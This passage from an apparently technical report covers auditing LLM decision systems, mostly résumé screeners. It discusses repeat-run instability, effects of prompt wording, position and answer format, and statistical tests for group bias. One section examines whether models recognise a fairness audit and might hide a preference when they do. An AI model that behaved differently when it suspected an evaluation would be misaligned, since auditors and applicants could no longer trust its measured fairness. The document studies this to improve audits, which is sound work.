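| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 9.0 | 33.1 | 43.9 | 22.1 | 14.9 | 21.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6.3 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 18.1 | 23.7 |

Across models, the floor for all six decisions together ranges from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, are at opposite ends of this range, and neither the vendor nor where the model ran explains the order. The least stable decision also differs from model to model. An assessor therefore cannot use a floor measured on another system, even one that does the same job.

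Some of the variation between models may come from their settings, because each ran at its own defaults. The researchers reached the two Claude models through software that did not show the sampling settings, and they had no independent confirmation of which models answered. The invented firm could easily have the same problem. Its measurement would still describe the service it uses, but nobody could confidently repeat the measurement elsewhere.

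Larger and newer models also give different answers when a case is repeated. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, used GPT-5.4 to decide from titles and abstracts which of 1,131 research records to keep for a literature review, a task much like résumé screening. Two runs under nominally identical conditions disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3 per cent. The runs kept similar numbers of records and found similar shares of the eligible ones, so comparing totals would not have revealed that 29 eligible records were kept in only one run. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports disagreement rates of 12, 15 and 20 per cent for three recent models that drew yes-or-no conclusions from identical simulated data.

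### When the question is the problem

Controlled-substance caution was the noisiest decision for three of the six clinical models, and it was the only decision without criteria. Bellibatlu and colleagues based urgency on an emergency-room handbook and pain relief on published guidance, but for controlled substances they asked only whether caution was appropriate, without mentioning prescription records or signs of misuse. They could not tell whether the model was undecided about the patients or understood the question differently each time. Excluding this decision lowers the main model's floor from 8.7 to 6.8 per cent.

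A résumé screener could have the same problem if its prompt asks whether an applicant is a "good fit". Before attributing a high floor to the model, the assessor should check whether two recruiters would understand the question the same way. If not, the firm should define "good fit" and measure again. The assessor should also check whether a low floor only means that the cases were easy. Testing a model on a patient with little pain, for example, shows almost nothing about how consistently it prescribes opioids.

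### Hard legal questions, and a different way of counting

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built a test from 500 difficult cases, all US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. A language model summarised the facts and the best arguments on each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. The researchers then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero.

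Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6 per cent of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. The unstable cases were mostly different for each model. Only 24 were unstable for all three, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in either answer. The two answers gave different weight to the same arguments. Reading a single answer, however carefully, would therefore not have revealed the instability.

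These percentages are not instability floors, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted a case as unstable if even one of 20 answers differed. A 19–1 split therefore counted as much as a 10–10 split, although only 19 of its 190 pairs of answers disagree (10 per cent), compared with 100 pairs (53 per cent) in a 10–10 split. Even if all of GPT-4o's unstable cases had split evenly, its pairwise disagreement would have been about 23 per cent, not 43. It was probably well below that, because many of its unstable cases were nearly unanimous.

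The share of cases that ever disagree also rises with the number of runs. An applicant with a 95 per cent chance of being shortlisted has about a 23 per cent chance of getting mixed answers in five runs, 40 per cent in ten and 64 per cent in twenty. The expected share of disagreeing pairs of runs stays at 9.5 per cent, so Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the pairwise figure for comparing studies. In one of their tests, they looked at tasks in which a model placed any clinical order. Half of these tasks produced different orders at least once in five runs, while 29 per cent of pairs of runs differed.

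Definitions of disagreement also vary. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a study that gave legal tasks to four models 1,000 times each. Consistency was 97 to 100 per cent on multiple-choice questions but only 17 to 61 per cent on complex legal analysis. An answer counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, a much stricter test than whether an applicant got the same decision. An assessor who quotes a published rate should check what the researchers counted.

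### Choosing the cases and the number of runs

A small set of cases can be badly misleading. In an early pass with only four vignettes, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured a floor of 13.6 per cent. Two of the six decisions appeared never to change, and the ranking of the others was very different from the later one. When they drew random subsets from the final sixteen vignettes, the floor was 3.9 per cent with four vignettes, 6.2 with eight and 9.4 with twelve. It was 8.7 with all sixteen, so it had not clearly settled even with the full set.

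More runs cannot make up for too few cases. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) show that an average result, such as a selection rate, has variance (*B* + *W*/*R*)/*N* when each of *N* cases is run *R* times. Here *B* is the variance of *p* from case to case, and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), or half the floor. Extra cases shrink both terms, while extra runs shrink only the second. When 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times each, about 80 per cent of the problems had the same result every time. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14 per cent. The researchers recommend a pilot with two or three runs, then spending the rest of the budget on more cases. Their models ran at a low temperature, so repetition might help more with a screener at the default setting.

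A similar trade-off applies to the floor. Suppose the invented firm can make 1,000 requests, and one applicant in five has even odds of either decision while the rest always get the same decision.

| Design | Margin of error on a floor of 10 per cent | Chance that an even-odds applicant looks stable |
|---|---|---|
| 500 applicants, 2 runs each | ±2.6 points | 50 per cent |
| 200 applicants, 5 runs each | ±2.9 points | 6 per cent |
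| 100 applicants, 10 runs each | ±4.0 points | 0.2 per cent |

Two runs per applicant give the best estimate of the floor but don't reliably show whose decisions are unstable. Five runs on 200 applicants lose little precision and identify most of the unstable cases, so they are a sensible default. The firm can then run the split cases another ten times to see how close their odds are to even. It should leave those extra runs out of the floor estimate, because it chose these cases for their earlier disagreement.

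Deliberately adding borderline cases distorts the floor in a different way. If the firm tested 50 applicants with even odds and 50 stable ones, the floor in its sample would be 25 per cent, although the floor among its real applicants is 10 per cent. To correct this, it can calculate the floor separately for each kind of case and weight the results by how common each kind is among real applicants. Here, 0.2 × 50 per cent plus 0.8 × 0 gives 10 per cent. The firm therefore needs a random sample of real applications to learn how common borderline cases are. It can identify borderline cases from the model's probabilities, if the provider supplies them, or from recruiters' judgement. Without such a sample, it should report the floor as applying only to its test cases, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with their vignettes.

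The confidence interval has to treat the applicant as the unit, because all the pairs from one applicant come from the same few runs. The assessor usually draws applicants at random from the sample, with replacement, keeping each person's runs together, and then recalculates the floor. The assessor repeats both steps a few thousand times and uses the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. With 100 applicants and ten runs each, the margin is about 4 percentage points either way. Treating the 4,500 pairs as independent observations would shrink it to 0.9 points and make the measurement look far more precise than it is.

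## Changing the wording, the order and the answer format

The instability floor covers only identical inputs, but in practice inputs vary a great deal. An assessor can test the effect of this variation by changing one thing that should not matter and measuring the flip rate.

### Variation that happens in use and variation that a prompt removes

In everyday use, applicants choose their own wording, length and layout, and only some mention hobbies. The software that extracts text from PDF files garbles some résumés and leaves others intact. If the system compares several candidates at once, they also differ in their position in the list. These differences can lead the system to make different decisions about two equally qualified people on the same day, and the organisation cannot remove them just by keeping its prompt fixed.

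The organisation chooses the wording of its instructions, the answer format and the order in which the prompt mentions "shortlist" and "reject", then uses the same version for every applicant. The main risk here is that the impact assessment's findings may not hold once someone edits the prompt. The choice of prompt also adds uncertainty to an adverse-impact ratio.

The invented firm sends its screener one résumé at a time, so candidates have no list position and the firm can skip the test for position effects. If it later compares candidates side by side and lists them alphabetically, any position effect would favor some surnames. Because some surname initials are more common in some ethnic groups than in others, this could produce a group difference even if the model ignored names.

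### Building a variant and checking its meaning

The assessor starts with a realistic case, changes one thing and keeps everything else identical. This can be difficult with instructions, because an apparent paraphrase can change the standard being applied. For example, someone who barely meets the requirements could correctly pass under "Shortlist applicants who meet the requirements" and fail under "shortlist strong applicants". If a careful human reader could reasonably decide differently after reading the two versions, the variant has changed the standard.

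Researchers have checked in several ways whether rewriting preserves meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models choose to protect from harm, used one model to rewrite 285 prompts. Two models from other developers then compared each rewrite with the original without seeing each other's verdicts, and the final analysis covered 262 prompts. Chen and Xiao used ordinary software to check rewritten résumés. A résumé passed if it kept the required facts, added no new skill from the job criteria and did not reveal how qualified the researchers had made the candidate. Of 510 résumés, 505 passed.

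Both methods can miss changes in meaning. A model acting as judge may miss the same nuance as the model under test, and software that looks for facts cannot detect when polished prose makes the same job sound more senior. An assessor should therefore ask people to read at least a sample of the variants, although people will not always agree. Roy and colleagues asked experts to compare résumés with versions that had lost a required qualification or gained a preferred one. About 80 per cent of the experts' 186 judgements went in the intended direction, even though the researchers had highlighted the edits.

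The assessor also needs a change that should alter the decision, because a system that rejects everybody would pass every other test. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, describe a mortgage applicant with a credit score of 672 where the rules require 680. A moving account of the applicant's housing problems should not change the rejection, but raising the score to 700 should. For each emotional story, they also wrote a neutral passage, such as one about a botanical garden, whose length was within 10 per cent of the story's. Comparing the decisions made with each passage separates the effect of emotion from the effect of a longer prompt.

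To test the effect of order, the assessor submits the same two candidates in both orders. Four candidates can appear in 24 orders, so a large test may need a balanced selection of orders in which each candidate appears equally often in each position. To test the effect of format, the assessor runs the same cases with each answer format.

### Subtracting the changes that would have happened anyway

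A flip rate includes ordinary self-disagreement. Suppose an applicant's chance of being shortlisted is *p* under the old wording and *q* under the new one. One run under each gives different decisions with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which is equal to

*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first two terms add up to the average of the instability floors under the two wordings. The last term is what the change in wording adds, and it is zero when the applicant's chance is the same under both wordings.

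The invented firm can measure all of this directly by running 200 résumés five times under each of two prompts. Suppose repeated runs disagree 10 per cent of the time under the current prompt and 12 per cent under the reworded one, while runs from different prompts disagree 15 per cent of the time. The average floor for the two prompts is 11 per cent, so the rewording accounts for the other 4 points. Those 4 points could mean that 4 per cent of applicants went from certain acceptance to certain rejection or the reverse, or that 16 per cent of applicants had their chance of acceptance change by 50 percentage points, since 0.16 × 0.5² is also 0.04. Reporting only the 15 per cent would make the rewording look almost four times as influential as it was.

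As in the counterfactual audit, the firm should also count gains and losses separately, because they can cancel out in the selection rate.

### Résumés rewritten with the same qualifications

Chen and Xiao's experiment, published in September 2026, is the most direct test of what happens when applicants present the same experience differently. The researchers took 17 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of jobs, and invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. They wrote a bullet-point résumé for each candidate, then produced the three rewrites described earlier (paragraphs, polished prose and text damaged by extraction) and a fourth that added repetitive summaries.

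The models scored every résumé separately. The researchers compared the scores of each pair of candidates for the same job, first with both résumés in their original form and then with both rewritten. The result changed in 28.5 per cent of comparisons for the most stable language model and 45.6 per cent for the least stable. Llama 3.1 8B was the best at ranking candidates, putting the stronger one ahead in 78.1 per cent of pairs, but 29.6 per cent of its results still changed. For one model, damaged layout changed 47.2 per cent of results, polished prose 40.4, paragraphs 38.0 and repetitive summaries 25.2.

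Part of this instability arises because the researchers counted any move between a win and a tie as a change. Of the 15 pairs that six candidates form, three match candidates of equal standing, where a one-point difference in score can easily break a tie. Even if every comparison between equals had changed, about 10 per cent of the comparisons between unequal candidates would still have changed for the most stable model.

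Chen and Xiao do not report how often decisions changed when the same prompt was rerun, so we can't tell how much of that remainder was chance. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, so their results do not give a rate for a large hosted model. The design may understate the problem, because both résumés in a comparison always had the same style, whereas in a real pool a polished résumé may compete with a badly extracted one.

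Two simple keyword-matching programs changed only 4.0 and 5.2 per cent of their results. Because the rewrites were designed to keep many of the phrases these programs match, the low rates do not show that they are better screeners. Both ranked the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half of the pairs.

### Details that should not count

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested whether irrelevant facts affect how language models score a patient's risk of needing hospital care. They invented 50 patients, each with 15 relevant characteristics such as current diagnosis and hours of sleep. They then added up to 50 irrelevant characteristics in batches of five, including eye color, favorite season and whether the patient likes chocolate. Four models scored every version five times under each of four prompts, for a total of 44,000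 requests.

The researchers averaged the five scores for each version and measured the absolute difference between that average and the score without the added facts. They report that the first five facts caused the largest jump in every model. Chance alone would produce such a jump. The starting point is zero by definition, because it compares the original version with itself, so the first comparison has to be higher. If repeated scores for one patient have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard deviation of about 0.63*s*, and its absolute value averages about 0.5*s* even if the added facts have no effect.

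A difference that keeps growing as more facts arrive is better evidence, since constant noise would not cause that. The difference grew for GPT-4o mini under all four prompts and for Llama 3.3 70B under three. With the study's own correction for multiple tests, it grew for Claude Sonnet 4.6 only under the neutral prompt and for Gemini 2.5 Flash under none, for a total of eight of the 16 combinations of model and prompt. Some of the growth could come from scores becoming noisier as the prompt gets longer, which would be a different problem for patients.

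The list of irrelevant facts is also open to challenge, because it includes exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist might well want to know. Other facts are clearly irrelevant, but some replies still gave them weight. One reply added 0.5 to a patient's risk for having a driving licence, and another subtracted 0.1 for picking up litter. The prompts may have encouraged this. The one that asked for a logical approach required contributions that added up exactly to the total, and a model could easily take that as a request to give every fact a number.

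Chun and Elkins found that emotional stories had almost no effect on decisions with firm rules. They gave eight models nine cases about loans, emergency triage and appeals against grades, and ran each version 20 times. Emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points compared with neutral text of similar length (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4). Decisions differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9 per cent), with about as many changes in one direction as in the other. The result held when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore such stories.

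The models did respond to changes in the prompt. When the researchers changed a fact that should have reversed the decision, the models responded correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, and most of the failures came from two grade appeals that required a judgement about documents. Seven of the eight models also followed a crude instruction to approve the case regardless.

The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but clear thresholds may explain the contrast. A credit score is either above 680 or below it, which leaves a sad story little room to influence the answer, whereas a psychiatric risk score has no such threshold. A screener that checks for three years of experience is probably like the loan cases, and one that looks for "potential" may be more like the risk scores.

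### Which position wins

Several studies find order effects, but they differ on which position the models favour. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between two people in 12 situations where being chosen was good, such as promotion, university admission or a mortgage. The models picked whoever came first in 57.2 per cent of 23,983 decisions. In 12 other situations where being chosen was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction, the effect was much weaker or absent.

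Rozado designed the experiment to study gender and ethnicity, so each pair of documents appeared twice with the demographic labels exchanged. The documents stayed in the same order, so the first one might have been the better of the two slightly more often by chance. If all 20 models received the same 600 pairs, chance could easily shift the result by 2 percentage points, and occasionally by 4. That is not enough to explain a 7-point departure from an even split, but it makes the evidence weaker than 23,983 independent decisions would be.

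Roy and colleagues did reverse the résumés, and found the opposite preference. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger résumé 58 per cent more often when it came second than when it came first, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 45 per cent more often. Both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. When four résumés were presented in all 24 possible orders, the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last, and less likely the closer it was to the top. Turner's *New Report Reveals The Quiet Biases Built Into AI Models* describes tests by the software engineer James Padolsey in which older models chose the second of two options about 61 per cent of the time. In one of those tests, an instruction intended to reduce the bias made it worse.

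| Source | Task | Favoured position | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Choose one of two people for something good | First | Chosen 57.2 per cent of the time |
| Rozado | Choose one of two people for something bad | Little or no preference | – |
| Roy and colleagues | Choose the stronger of two résumés | Second | Stronger résumé chosen up to 58 per cent more often |
| Roy and colleagues | Choose one of four résumés | Last | Falls steadily towards the top |
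| Turner | Choose one of two responses | Second | Chosen about 61 per cent of the time |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rank four applications, ties allowed | First | Gains 0.11 places on average |

The studies used different models, tasks and rules about ties, and none of them explains the disagreement. An assessor therefore cannot rely on a published study for the direction of the effect, let alone its size.

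A modest overall preference for the first-listed candidate can also hide many reversals. Suppose the invented firm compares 200 pairs of résumés in both orders. The same candidate wins both times in 130 pairs, the first-listed candidate wins both times in 50, and the second-listed candidate wins both times in 20. The first-listed candidate has won 230 of 400 comparisons, or 57.5 per cent, but the winner changed in 70 of the 200 pairs, or 35 per cent. The firm would need to repeat each order to learn how many of those 70 changed because of position and how many would have changed anyway.

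### Yes or no, a score or a ranking

The answer format affects how well a system detects real differences between applicants. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from one résumé for each of 14 jobs and asked four models for a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5 and a score from 0 to 100. They ran every version 20 times. The average judgement should have fallen for every job, and the table shows how many jobs it fell for.

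| Model | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weakened résumé as often as the original for 12 of the 14 jobs. Its decisions would look very stable in a yes-or-no test, but mainly because it hardly responded to missing qualifications. Checklists asking whether each qualification was present did not solve the problem either, as the models identified between 26 per cent and 87 per cent of the missing ones.

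Even the labels on a scale can change the score a model gives. In Padolsey's tests, according to Turner, models gave the same sexist text a much higher sexism score on a scale from A to E than on one from 1 to 5. They seemed to treat a high number as praise.

Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026) suggested that the answer format can also reverse a finding of discrimination. In that study of charitable aid, models favoured applicants from minority groups when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked requests side by side. If that were true in general, an organisation could get the audit result it wanted by choosing the format.

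### Testing the reversal with 40,726 requests

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used applications that differed only in the name and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. The researchers chose their main test before collecting the data.

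The study had 36 planned comparisons, covering four demographic groups in three fields and three formats. One or two of these would probably look significant by chance, so the study used a standard correction that sets a stricter threshold. None of the 36 passed it, and the study found no reversal between rating and ranking.

A result like this is convincing only if the test could have detected a real difference. In hiring, Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than White applicants with identical applications (interval 0.002 to 0.092). That is about half of Lukk's 0.090 and may be a small real advantage. Their rate of yes decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower (interval −0.5 to 0.2).

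The first ranking results were too imprecise to rule out the penalty that Lukk had found, so the researchers collected 12,000 more rankings of individual applications. With these included, the study rules out a hiring penalty larger than about 0.05 places in a list of four, whereas Lukk's largest was 0.067. It cannot rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage. The researchers also planted differences in the triage rankings to test their method. It recovered 0.48 of a planted difference of 0.50, but could not reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less.

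The first application in a list gained 0.11 places on average, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. In standard deviations, this gain was about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings (0.094 against 0.049). The gap between those two figures is uncertain, so the evidence does not establish that position matters more than demographic group.

Rewording the instruction seemed at first to turn a small advantage for Black applicants in hiring into a large disadvantage. Under the original wording, Black names received an average rating of 3.20 and White names 3.15. The averages were 3.01 and 3.43 under one new wording, and 3.05 and 3.48 under another.

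The cause was the way the researchers had paired names with applications. Because of an arithmetical coincidence in their schedule, each application in the rewording test was paired with only some of the names, and Black names were paired more often with weaker applications. The applications given Black names in that test had already averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those given White names. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effects of the new wordings were −0.01 and −0.02 points. They then repeated the test with each application used equally often for every group, and the effects were 0.01 and −0.01.

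This finding concerns the difference between groups, for two paraphrases in one field. It does not show that individual ratings stay the same when the wording changes. Ten applicants could each lose a point while ten others each gain one, and the difference between groups would not change if both sets of applicants had the same mix of groups.

### When a model recognises the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran found that when a list contained the same résumé under four different names, models gave all four candidates the same rank every time. The models also tied every list in which the four résumés differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a sensible answer for identical applications, so the ties need not mean that the models recognised an obvious test and hid a preference. Such a list doesn't show how a model would treat different people.

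To get usable rankings, the researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality. Across many lists, each group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position, so the researchers could still estimate its average advantage. For comparison, they also built lists with the same mix of quality but no demographic differences.

They then showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. The answer depended heavily on the answer format. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they identified all the obvious audits as fairness tests, but they also chose that answer for 70 per cent of the disguised lists and 74 per cent of the lists with no demographic difference. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89 per cent of the obvious audits as tests of fairness or bias, 2 per cent of the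 disguised lists and none of the applications shown singly.

Offering "a test of fairness" as an option evidently prompted much of the apparent recognition. The open answers suggest that disguising an audit works, and that submitting each résumé separately under different names, as the invented firm did, is also fairly inconspicuous. They do not show whether recognising an audit changes a decision, because every obvious audit in the study also contained identical applications. A model's later description of a request is also only indirect evidence of how it handled that request.

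### How much of the sensitivity is an artefact

Earlier studies reported large effects from small changes in prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites accuracy differences of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, and of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the reported effect came from how researchers scored the answers.

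Older scoring methods often looked for a fixed pattern in the reply, or compared the probabilities of the answer options without using a reply. They could mark a correct answer wrong if the model gave it in an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompts each. With the older method, the accuracy of Gemma 2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether the replies were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Rankings of the models also became much more consistent across prompts. On mathematics problems, where the older scoring software already recognised equivalent answers, the results had already been stable.

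This is good evidence that the most extreme figures exaggerate the problem, but weaker evidence that individual decisions are stable. Human reviewers checked 50 questions from each set and found that only 73 per cent received the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 52 per cent. Average accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

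As with the legal questions, though, one differing result among the 12 was enough to count a question as unstable. If every unstable question had split 11 to 1, two randomly chosen prompts would disagree on about 4.5 per cent of all questions. If every one had split evenly, they would disagree on about 15 per cent. Either rate might be acceptable for a quiz, but for a shortlist even the lower one means that about one applicant in 22 gets a different answer because the prompt was written differently.

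Unlike in a quiz, scoring is also part of the system being assessed. If a screener's software expects "shortlist" and treats "I would shortlist this applicant" as a rejection, the applicant loses a place on the shortlist. Fixing the software would solve the problem, but an assessor who quietly replaced it with one that accepts more phrasings would be testing a system the firm does not use.

The artefact argument explains some of the results in hiring and medicine better than others. Faulty sample construction produced the apparent effect of wording in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, and ordinary noise can explain the initial jump in the psychiatric scores. Ties and missing repeat runs make Chen and Xiao's flip rates hard to interpret, though probably not meaningless. Roy and colleagues' order effect is much harder to dismiss, because they placed the same résumés in every order and called each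 model 20 times. Neither a mismatch between résumés nor a few unlucky replies can explain it.

Badly matched tests can also make a system look fairer than it is. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) asked five small models to summarise 250 invented résumés for a social worker's job, each under names typical of four ethnic groups. The summaries scored nearly the same for every group on a common quality measure, which counts overlap with a reference text. The researchers then had another model play a hiring manager who read only the summaries. When Llama 2 7B wrote the summaries, the simulated manager invited applicants with White names to interview about 5 percentage points more often than those with Black or Hispanic names. The gap shrank considerably when Llama 2 summarised the résumés without names, which suggests the summaries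 were its main source.

Zollo and colleagues found similar problems in tests of offensive replies. Gemma 2 2B did worse than the larger Gemma 2 9B when hostile questions were asked on their own, but better when the same questions followed a few ordinary exchanges. In another test, the model that appeared most biased against women overall appeared least biased when one particular model had written the hostile questions. These models are now old and the hiring manager was simulated, so the exact numbers matter little, but the mismatch in the test design could affect a new model just as easily.

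A mismatch in answer format does not always change the result. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their yes-or-no test with function calls, a structured format that lets a model pass its decision directly to other software. The difference between Black and White applicants was 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so they again found no clear effect.

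## Testing for differences between groups when decisions are unstable

An interval such as −1.2 to 4.2 points reflects only the kinds of variation included in its calculation. More data reduces some kinds of instability in a comparison between groups, but not others.

When the invented firm's screener could either select or reject an applicant, the decision is down to chance. Chance decides each of these cases separately, so over 1,000 applicants the lucky and unlucky decisions largely cancel out. A new prompt, however, affects every applicant. If it halves both groups' selection rates, the ratio between those rates stays the same. But if it gives more weight to unbroken employment, and people in group B have more career breaks, it puts group B as a whole at a disadvantage. Testing more applicants would measure that disadvantage more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

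Careless scheduling can create a false difference in the same way. If the firm tests all the group A names in the morning and all the group B names in the evening, any change at the provider between the two runs will look like an effect of the names. Mixing the two sets together and sending them in random order prevents this.

### What a flip rate can detect

In the firm's counterfactual audit, 12 per cent of decisions changed when the name changed, compared with a floor of about 10 per cent. Suppose a résumé has probability *p* of being shortlisted with a group A name and *q* with a group B name. The formula for reworded prompts also applies to names. As Bellibatlu and colleagues show, the expected flip rate is therefore the average of the two floors plus (*p* − *q*)², the square of the name's effect.

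Because the effect is squared, all but the largest effects barely change the flip rate. Suppose a résumé has a 0.5 chance of a favorable decision under one name and 0.6 under the other. The floors are 0.50 and 0.48, with an average of 0.49. The effect adds 0.1², or 0.01, which brings the flip rate to 0.50. A difference of ten percentage points would matter a great deal to an applicant, but it raises the flip rate by only one percentage point.

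A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness. If the assessor measured the floor under only one name, the flip rate can be lower than the floor even when the name affects the decision. For example, if the chance of a given decision is 0.6 under the first name and 0.7 under the second, the flip rate is 0.46, while the floor under the first name is 0.48.

The firm's excess of 2 percentage points is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the name changes a typical applicant's chance by 14 points, since 0.14² is about 0.02, or that the name alone decides the outcome for 2 per cent of applicants. It could also be sampling error, because with 500 résumés the flip rate has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, and the floor has a margin of error too.

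Bellibatlu and colleagues came close to a false finding in their pilot. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, but 5 of 24 changed even when the description was identical. Both figures are affected by the wording error that led the researchers to set the pilot aside. Mentioning eye colour, an irrelevant detail, changed two decisions, and mentioning an invented nationality changed one. Controls like these help to separate a reaction to race from a reaction to any unfamiliar word.

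### Using the direction of the changes

Unlike a flip rate, McNemar's test takes into account which name did better. It excludes the résumés that got the same decision under both names and tests whether decisions on the rest favour one group more often than expected from 50/50 chance.

The test needs only one run under each name and no estimate of the floor. If the name has no effect, *p* equals *q* for every résumé, so "yes under A, no under B" is as likely as the reverse, however unstable the screener is. In the firm's audit, 35 of the 60 changes favoured the group A name and 25 favoured the group B name. Sixty tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a preference. A split of 39 to 21 would have been statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

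A test that uses the direction of the flips needs far fewer résumés than one that uses only their rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.5 and 0.6, a signed test needs about 390 résumés. A test based on the flip rate needs about 19,600, even if the assessor already knows the floor exactly.

The signed test has its own weakness, because opposite effects cancel out. A screener might favour women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, with no advantage to either overall. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this using decision rates from their main clinical model. In one scenario the patient's description raised every probability by 0.10, and in another it raised half and lowered the other half by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of simulated audits in which the signed test found a difference.

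| Cases | No effect | Every probability up by 0.10 | Half up, half down by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 14.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 44.2 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 94.4 | 5.2 |

With 300 cases, the test almost always detected the uniform effect and almost never the mixed one, although the flip rate was about 12 per cent in both. An assessor who suspects opposite effects can run the signed test separately for each type of job, provided they choose the types before seeing the results. Testing for effects on individual applicants takes far more runs. Detecting a change in probability from 0.5 to 0.6 for a single résumé takes roughly 390 runs under each name.

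The table also shows how little a small audit can detect. With four patients, as in the pilot, even four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, planning for 25 changed decisions. At their main model's floor of 8.7 per cent, that takes about 289 cases, but the number ranges from 140 for the least stable clinical decision to 1,125 for the most stable. They stress that this is not a power calculation, which has to start from the size of effect the assessor wants to detect.

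### Showing that a difference is small

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. The smallest difference a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. In the firm's audit, the standard error of the name effect is 1.5 percentage points, so the audit could reliably detect only differences of about 4.3 points or more. The observed advantage was 2 points. To reliably detect a real difference of that size, the firm would need about 2,350 résumés, each tested under both names.

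Repeated runs help here because comparing each résumé with itself removes most of the variation between applicants. Running the 500 résumés five times under each name would lower the detectable difference to about 2.5 points, but using the same 5,000 requests to run 2,500 different résumés once under each name would lower it to 1.9 points.

An equivalence test checks whether the data exclude any difference large enough to matter. The assessor sets a margin in advance and declares the groups equivalent only if the whole 90 per cent interval lies inside it. The firm's interval runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the groups would count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3.

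The result therefore depends on the margin, and 5 points would be too wide. The firm's selection rates, 30 and 25 per cent, differ by 5 points, so with that margin the firm would dismiss as negligible a name effect big enough to explain the whole difference. A margin of 2 points is easier to defend, but the firm would need about 2,600 résumés to have a good chance of passing, even if names had no effect.

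Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the effects reported in the earlier study of charitable aid. For hiring ratings, they ruled out a difference of more than 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. They acknowledge that their bounds leave out variation between runs. Including it could push the hiring bound past the margin.

### The uncertainty in a ratio of 0.83

Assessors usually calculate an interval for an adverse-impact ratio on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are changes of equal size. To approximate the variance of the log ratio, they divide each group's rejection rate by its number of shortlisted applicants and add the two results. For the firm, the variance is 0.70/300 + 0.75/250, or 0.0053, so the standard error is 0.073 and the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.72 to 0.96.

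This interval treats the 2,000 applicants as a sample from a larger pool, so it applies to applicants in general. The firm may also want to know how its screener treats these particular people. The US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of questions.

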